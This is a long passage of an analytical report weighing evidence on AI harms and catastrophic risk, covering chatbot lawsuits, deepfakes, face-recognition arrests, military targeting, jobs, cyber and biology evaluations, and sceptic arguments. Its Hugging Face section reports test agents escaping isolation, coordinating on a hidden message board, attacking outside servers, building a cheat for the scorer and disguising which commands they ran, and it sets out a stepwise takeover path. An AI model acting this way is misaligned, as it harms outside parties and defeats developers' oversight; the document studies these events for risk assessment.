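The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of victims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints from 13 and 14 October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The eight states share lawyers and long passages of text, so their suits are not eight independent findings. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, but also cite the collection of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also want to restrict work on models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that such models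 share human values. The officials therefore appear to be concerned about both present and future harms. No court has yet upheld their allegations.

News coverage is an unreliable sample too. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide, but several of those may describe the same person, so 35 is not a count of deaths. Only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation.

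Medical records are less biased towards tragedy. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot". It found 38 patients who seemed to have been harmed by using chatbots, most often because their delusions worsened. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, blames chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. He calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", since the search could find only cases that staff had written down. But it would also have missed unrecorded cases in which chatbots helped patients, and it did find 32 patients who seemed to use them constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

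Even a doctor who knows the patient may not be able to separate a chatbot's effect from other causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, cautions that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis.

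OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best figures on scale. The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that its detectors raise some false alarms. Because these signs are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimates substantially. If the detectors wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%.

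These users are in distress, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT has harmed them. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die at that rate, about 72,000 of them die by suicide each year, and some will have talked to it in their last weeks even if it has no effect on anyone. Dozens of deaths after long conversations are therefore weak evidence that the conversations killed those people, and what the chatbot wrote to them is better evidence.

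A real effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, far more than the lawsuits cover but too few to stand out in national statistics. If ChatGPT prevented that many suicides, the effect would be just as hard to notice. Many of the people exposed are young. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that 64% of American teenagers say they use chatbots and 19% say they use them for mental health advice.

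Chatbots have also come up in murder investigations. In early 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but had not told the police because it had not identified credible or imminent planning. This shows that the company missed a chance to warn someone, but not that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The authorities may have missed chances too, since police had removed guns from her home and the household later got them back.

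AI companies could try to prevent violence by reporting more users to the police. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned that they might then become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". If they did, this safeguard would also cause more privacy loss.

### Sexual images of real people and of children

In late December 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites one estimate that put the output at 6,700 images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI then limited its image tools to paying subscribers and said it had stopped edits that put real people in "revealing clothing".

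The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and did not check whether they had consented, so three million is not the number of victims. The episode is well established because the images were public and xAI changed its product in response.

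The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse material taken off the internet, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Its analysts view the material themselves, so the videos almost certainly exist. The count also depends on where the analysts look, so the rise is a less certain measure of how much production has grown.

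Atherton lists other cases, from schools in Tasmania, Texas and Illinois, where fake nude images of pupils reportedly circulated. His list has only 12 records of sexual images for three months, so it must omit nearly all such cases.

AI's role as a cause is much clearer for fake nude photographs than for the suicides. People made such fakes long before image generators existed, but each one took skill and time, and nobody could have made thousands an hour by hand.

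### Arrests after a false face match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Police had searched a database using a blurry still from the shop's security video, and the face recognition software had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match.

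The software made the first mistake, but the police then accepted an identification from someone who had seen only the video. Searching a large database makes false matches likely. If software wrongly matches one face in a million and the police search 50 million photographs, it will return about 50 innocent people and at most one thief. A match can be a useful lead if detectives go on to check alibis, but it is very poor evidence by itself.

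In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. Atherton's records include Kimberlee Williams, whom Maryland police allegedly arrested and detained on the basis of a face match in 2021, and Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber arrested in Florida in 2024. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always disclose that they used the software. To know whether face recognition increases wrongful arrests overall, we would also need to know how many innocent people police would have arrested on eyewitness evidence alone.

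### Reports of AI in military targeting

The public evidence about Lavender, the Israeli army's targeting tool, is mostly testimony. Yuval Abraham's 2024 report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They told him that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify suspected terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

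If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army killed, or how many it would have targeted without the software. According to the same officers, commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People made that rule, and following it could have killed many civilians even if the list had contained no errors.

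Even less is known about AI's part in the American strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026. Atherton describes the targeting system in his record of the strike as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. In another record, he says the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard connected with the strike as one of an unrelated disaster. People who used these chatbots to check the news would have found it harder to learn what had happened.

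These reports are weaker evidence than the chat logs in Wan's case, but the possible death toll is much larger. If even a tenth of the people Lavender reportedly marked by mistake died as a result, that would be several hundred deaths, more than in all the chatbot lawsuits.

### Young people's jobs

Lost work rarely produces a case report, so economists compare groups of workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, are those in which language models can do many of the tasks. In the first version of the study, a year earlier, they used payroll records and found a relative decline of 13%. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they are not claiming that AI has destroyed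 jobs across the economy.

Other economists have found little effect. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that it saw no sign of a link between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and reported in 2025 that chatbots had made no significant difference to pay or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1%.

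These results conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is not unemployed, so young people's employment in exposed jobs can fall without a spike in graduate unemployment. The Danish study mainly measured what happened to people already in work, whereas much of the Stanford gap could come from firms hiring fewer beginners. An average across workers of all ages can also hide a large effect on a small group.

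The gap may be due to remote work rather than AI. The jobs that language models can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and a company with scattered staff may prefer experienced recruits because nobody sits beside beginners to train them. Another possible cause is that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The Stanford economists tested some of these explanations in 2025 and still found the decline outside computing and in jobs that people can't do from home. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this kind of comparison can't rule out every other difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

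If AI is the cause, the losses could be comparable to those from fraud. If a million young people would otherwise be working in these occupations, a 19% gap means 190,000 fewer jobs. If each person affected earns $20,000 a year less elsewhere, together they lose $3.8 billion a year, compared with the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The million and the $20,000 are invented, but neither is extreme.

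### How wide a definition of privacy?

Some of these harms might count as privacy loss, which would support the composition claim. But under a narrow definition that covers only personal information, a sexual deepfake mostly isn't privacy loss, because the naked body in it is invented and reveals nothing true about the victim.

American lawyers have long used a broader idea of privacy. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted privacy cases into four types, including using somebody's likeness without permission and presenting them to the public in a false light. Either could cover a deepfake. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, lists discrimination and physical, economic and psychological injury among the harms that privacy violations can cause.

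If the face recognition software had been right, the police would still have searched through millions of people's licence photographs, but they would have arrested the thief instead of Williams. The search is arguably a privacy loss even on the narrow definition. Williams's arrest was a loss of liberty caused by an error, and it counts as a privacy harm only if the definition includes whatever follows from the search.

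| Harm | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Death after a chatbot's advice | Not privacy | Not privacy |
| Sexual deepfake | Mostly not privacy | Privacy |
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | The search only | Search and arrest |
| Strike on a wrongly chosen target | The surveillance only | Surveillance, and arguably the strike |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Not privacy | Not privacy |

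Under the narrow definition, the composition claim clearly holds only if harm is measured by the number of messages. It may also hold in dollars, but only if AI caused little of the employment gap. Under the broad definition, millions of sexual images also count toward the claim, and it could well be true by number of people affected. But its supporters would then be counting child abuse images and false imprisonment as everyday harms.

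If harm is measured in deaths, the claim looks weak on either definition. Fraud and fake images have been linked to some deaths. Atherton lists the suicide of a teenager in Laredo, Texas, to which an AI-generated video allegedly contributed. But most of the deaths in these reports followed military strikes or conversations with chatbots, and the strikes are not privacy violations in any ordinary sense.

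## Capability tests and agent incidents that bear on catastrophe

The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about the years ahead, so researchers look for precursors, which are abilities or behaviour that a catastrophe would need and that might appear first. They have concentrated on cyberattacks, biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't reliably stop it.

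### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get when it tells them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

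AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a network focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company has a model with this ability.

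Real networks are harder to attack than AISI's simulated ones. AISI gave the models access to the simulated networks from the start, had no defenders watching for intruders, and set no penalty for triggering alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside. The tests can't show how the model would do against a well-defended network.

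In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic said that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got into a small number of the organisations, and as far as outsiders know, the harm was stolen information. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account.

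Developers also set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds concern "severe harm", which its April 2025 framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, about seven months after it first treated a model as High. Anthropic has similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

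| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, at first as a precaution |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
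| Anthropic, CB-1 | Give significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons | Reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Give significant help in making new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Not reached, according to Anthropic in June 2026 |

These ratings are the developers' own judgements of what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. A developer may gain by making its product look powerful or safe, so independent tests such as AISI's are better evidence. AISI's published results for two earlier models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, suggest that OpenAI's rating of Astra isn't mere advertising.

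There is no public evidence that the espionage campaign killed anyone. Cyberattacks kill indirectly, for example by leaving a hospital unable to treat patients. To cause mass deaths, attackers would have to get into the systems that run power, water or hospitals in many places, defeat the safety equipment and manual backups, and keep services down for weeks while engineers tried to restore them. Causing very large financial losses takes fewer steps. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American government blamed on the Russian military, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide without the use of language models. That is about ten times the damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

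### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models do well on written tests of biology, but making a virus also requires skill with cells, samples and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that isn't known to cause disease.

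The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

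Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis planned after the results came in, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

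Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher completion rates for the core tasks, at 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because a video shows how to handle a sample better than text can. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

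A modest effect could still matter. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of causing a pandemic in the next decade, such a pandemic would kill ten million people, and AI multiplies the chance by 1.42. AI would then add 0.42 percentage points of risk, or 42,000 expected deaths. The 1% and the ten million are invented, and nobody knows whether an effect on separate laboratory tasks would carry over to an attack. But the example shows why "no significant difference" in a trial of 153 people doesn't settle the question.

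Anthropic's ratings seem to conflict with the trial, because Anthropic treats its CB-1 threshold as reached. That threshold concerns people with basic technical training, much like the participants, most of whom were undergraduates. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's latest models are about a year newer than most of those in the trial. Another is that a developer choosing safeguards may reasonably assume that a model is dangerous before anyone has proved it. Anthropic also wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A trial of novices can't test that claim, because experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, and so might benefit more than the participants did.

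Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. No team seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

There is no public record of a biological attack that AI made possible. The trial left out getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would need to do. An attacker would also have to produce a pathogen that causes disease and spreads between people, and then release it without being caught. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, though, it can kill millions of people without further work by the attacker, whereas an attacker who shuts down a power station has to keep engineers from restarting it.

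### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It reduced its usual safeguards for the tests and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal system and to reach the internet. They then broke into outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release did most of this.

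At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and set the scope.

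Early reports gave a milder picture. In July Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for test answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Investigators later found that, within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked on every exercise. The agents had read that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. In their written reasoning, the reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

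Some agents also tested ways to falsify the record of their own actions. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. The examples were short tests and easy to spot, and Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive human readers. But a method that hides a command from an automatic scorer could also hide it from a person reading the same record.

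The harm to Hugging Face was small by the standards of a catastrophe. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, and no account mentions injuries. The incident fits part of California's definition, since the agents evaded their developer's control, but the harm was far below fifty casualties or a billion dollars. OpenAI ended the attack by stopping the tests and isolating the model. The agents controlled computers, not factories or weapons, and they were trying to pass a test rather than to keep themselves running.

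OpenAI was slow to stop them. One agent first messaged others on 12 May, during an earlier training run. An internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how serious these findings were. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. In the meantime, agents had gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

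Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. This weakens Richards and colleagues' 2023 argument that each step towards disaster would give people a chance to see the danger and intervene. OpenAI had that chance in May, when stopping the agents would have prevented the attack. It did intervene in July, before the harm became large.

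Anthropic had similar incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed that, starting in April, its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. So the problem isn't limited to one developer. Staff errors contributed at both companies. Companies can correct many such errors, but they will also make new ones, and a more capable model will be able to exploit more of them.

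### How far from a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Compared with those cases, Cotra wrote, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Several steps remain in the path Cotra describes. Agents would first have to set up a hidden group inside an AI company and keep it running. They would then disable the systems meant to find it and recruit newer, more capable models. The company would have to hand over more and more of its work to the compromised systems. Finally, governments and armies would have to come to depend on them. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

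"More than 50% of the way" is an impression, and nobody knows how much harder the later steps are. The last two steps also depend on people, since a company can decide how much of its work to hand over and an army can keep its own systems separate. Some readers doubted her description. One suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong term for a system that was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information helped. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no internet connection.

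The reader who preferred a simpler explanation may be right about the cause, but an agent that attacks an outside company to pass a test is dangerous even if it has no wish for power. The question about the internet connection is a stronger point against Cotra, because it suggests that ordinary security could have prevented this incident. Such security would be harder to apply to agents that do useful work for a company, since many of them need access to the internet and to the company's internal systems.

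### AI as a normal technology

Many sceptics would say that these tests and incidents exaggerate the danger because they show what AI can do rather than what it does in the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control.

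Part of their case is that AI takes time to spread, because after researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Electricity brought factories few gains for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

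Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable system has little power if people limit what it can reach. In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict its power through audits, limited access rights, automatic shut-offs and other methods that engineers already use.

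They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

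The comparison doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Astronomers dealt with the asteroid by measuring it more carefully, and they would have had years to act if an impact had looked likely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects defining a category of "speculative risk" and then giving it low priority. It also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it without first giving it the right goals.

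The essay supports the claim that catastrophe is distant less than people often assume, because it excludes military AI and treats misuse separately. The journalist Derek Thompson questioned its view of risk in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan then clarified their position on misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from cyberattacks.

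Kapoor and Narayanan remain optimistic about defence. Software that finds flaws in programs far faster than people can has been free for years, and it has helped defenders because they can examine their own systems thoroughly and fix them. That is good evidence about tools that find flaws, but weaker evidence about models like Mythos Preview, which can also link several flaws into a complete attack. On biology, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skills. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The trial with novices supports this argument, although it can't rule out that newer models help more.

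Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, slower damage to society matters far more than catastrophe. Their examples include discrimination, job losses, inequality, concentrated power and mass surveillance. They don't list fraud, and spam could fit only under what they call pollution of the information ecosystem. So their argument, the most detailed one against the fear of catastrophe, doesn't lead to the claim that near-term AI risks are mainly spam, fraud and privacy loss.

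### The argument from missing precursors

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) argues more directly from the absence of precursors. El Louadi writes that the usual story of an AI catastrophe requires AI that keeps improving itself, then a superintelligence, then lethal goals that nobody can correct. He finds no example of sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness", or misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct, sixty years after I. J. Good described the idea. He concludes that we should become more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon.

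He supports this with two trends. Models have improved smoothly as developers spent more on computing, without the sudden acceleration that self-improvement might cause. And yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending rose steeply. MMLU is a poor choice here because leading models were already scoring around 90%, which left no room for large gains. The smooth trend is real, but it doesn't imply safety. In AISI's tests, models went from failing beginners' exercises to taking over a simulated network in about two years, without sudden self-improvement.

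The absence of a warning sign is evidence against a risk only to the extent that we should have expected to see the sign by now. Suppose someone in 2020 thought there was a 50% chance that advanced AI would turn out to be hard to control, and a 20% chance that, if so, clear signs would appear by the end of 2025. If no signs appeared, the 50% should fall to about 44%. The change is small because the signs probably wouldn't have appeared that early even if AI were going to be hard to control. The sixty years since Good wrote add almost no evidence, because for most of that time computers were far too weak to show any of these signs.

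If a quiet 2025 counts as evidence of safety, the events of July 2026 can't be irrelevant. Suppose clear signs appear in 2026, and they are three times as likely in a world where AI is hard to control as in one where it isn't. The 44% should then rise to about 71%. These numbers are invented too, and people will disagree about whether the break-ins count as clear signs.

El Louadi's third precursor, lethal misalignment that nobody can correct, would already be the catastrophe, or a large part of it. A society that waits to observe it before taking precautions will take them too late.

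### Danger without general intelligence

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and El Louadi's paper is about superintelligence. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that people who doubt that artificial general intelligence will arrive should still worry about narrower systems. Models are already far better at some tasks than at others. An expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, whether or not it could also run a company. Large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either.

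This argument is a good answer to people who infer safety from the limits of today's systems. It shows that a model could have one dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that any existing model has enough of it. The article concedes that loss of control does depend on general intelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that this concession went slightly too far, because agents well short of a general superintelligence escaped their developer's control for a time and attacked another company. A permanent loss of control, with agents that people can't switch off, would still require much greater ability.

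### Which sceptical claims have held up?

Events in 2026 contradict one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main assumptions, that benefits and risks come mostly from deploying AI rather than from developing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and the main model was not available to the public. Slow adoption by hospitals and offices does not protect against this kind of accident.

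Their view that early tests would expose badly behaved systems has held up only in part. They imagine a robot that, told to fetch paperclips quickly, ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and they expect its makers to shut it down and redesign it at once. The tests at OpenAI exposed dangerous behaviour, but it was not confined to the test, and more than two months passed between the first message and the shutdown. They also wrote that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents in July were both dangerous and ineffective, since they broke into a real company and gained nothing on their test.

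Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction now looks doubtful, though it has not been refuted. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that donations are weak evidence about more harmful requests, because people often give to charity willingly.

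El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness". If the phrase is read moderately, that is out of date, because agents divided up work, reasoned about how the scorer would judge them, and gave up their own chance of passing to gain information for others. The statement still holds if the phrase is read more strongly, as requiring long-term plans to gain power. He also wrote that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but he cited no source, and the claim needs one after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

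El Louadi's statement about self-improvement still partly holds. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. Claude's role is a good deal larger than what El Louadi found in 2025, but it doesn't improve itself without human help.

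The sceptics' best-supported claim is that AI has been slow to affect the economy as a whole. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, even Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to be called abnormal, agrees that growth and unemployment so far look as they would with an ordinary new technology. The distinction between capability and power also still holds. OpenAI's agents could take over servers, but they controlled nothing that could kill large numbers of people, and OpenAI could still switch them off. How long that remains true depends partly on how much access companies and governments choose to give such agents.

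## Surveys and forecasts over different periods

Researchers also ask people to judge the chance of a catastrophe in the next five or fifty years, because capability tests and incident reports don't measure it. In several surveys, the same people judged the same risks for different periods, and their answers depended heavily on the period.

### One risk with three ranks

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, over 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other fields rated the severity of 33 global risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the biggest rise in rank of any risk. Biodiversity loss climbed almost as far, from 26th to 2nd, and its severity score worsened more than AI's.

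| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (tariffs, sanctions and the like) | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8 | 30 | 5 |

AI's rank for 2026 is hard to compare with the other two because it comes from a different kind of question. Each respondent chose a single top risk for the year, and the Forum counted the votes. AI got 4% of them, or about 50 people, which was enough for eighth place because the votes were so spread out that the top risk got only 18%. For the longer periods, the Forum ranked the risks by severity scores. If 4% of respondents thought AI was the year's greatest danger and the other 96% thought it trivial, AI would do fairly well in the vote but have a low average severity score.

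The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's 30th place. Respondents may think the danger is still fairly distant, or they may see AI as part of other risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, someone worried about deepfakes in next year's election may have given misinformation a high score and AI a low one. The low rank would then show little about how dangerous people think AI is.

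Most fraud would fall under "crime and illicit economic activity", which ranked 29th over ten years, 14 places lower than in the previous year's survey. Cyber insecurity, which includes some theft of personal data, ranked 6th over two years. Surveillance and online harms are separate items on the list, but the Forum mentions neither in its overview of the results. So the respondents ranked cyber insecurity far above AI over two years, and AI far above crime over ten. However, they were rating severity, and their rankings can't be converted into probabilities.

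### Twenty-two people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and Karger work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

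The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven participants who were "concerned" about AI were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The other eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who were in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site.

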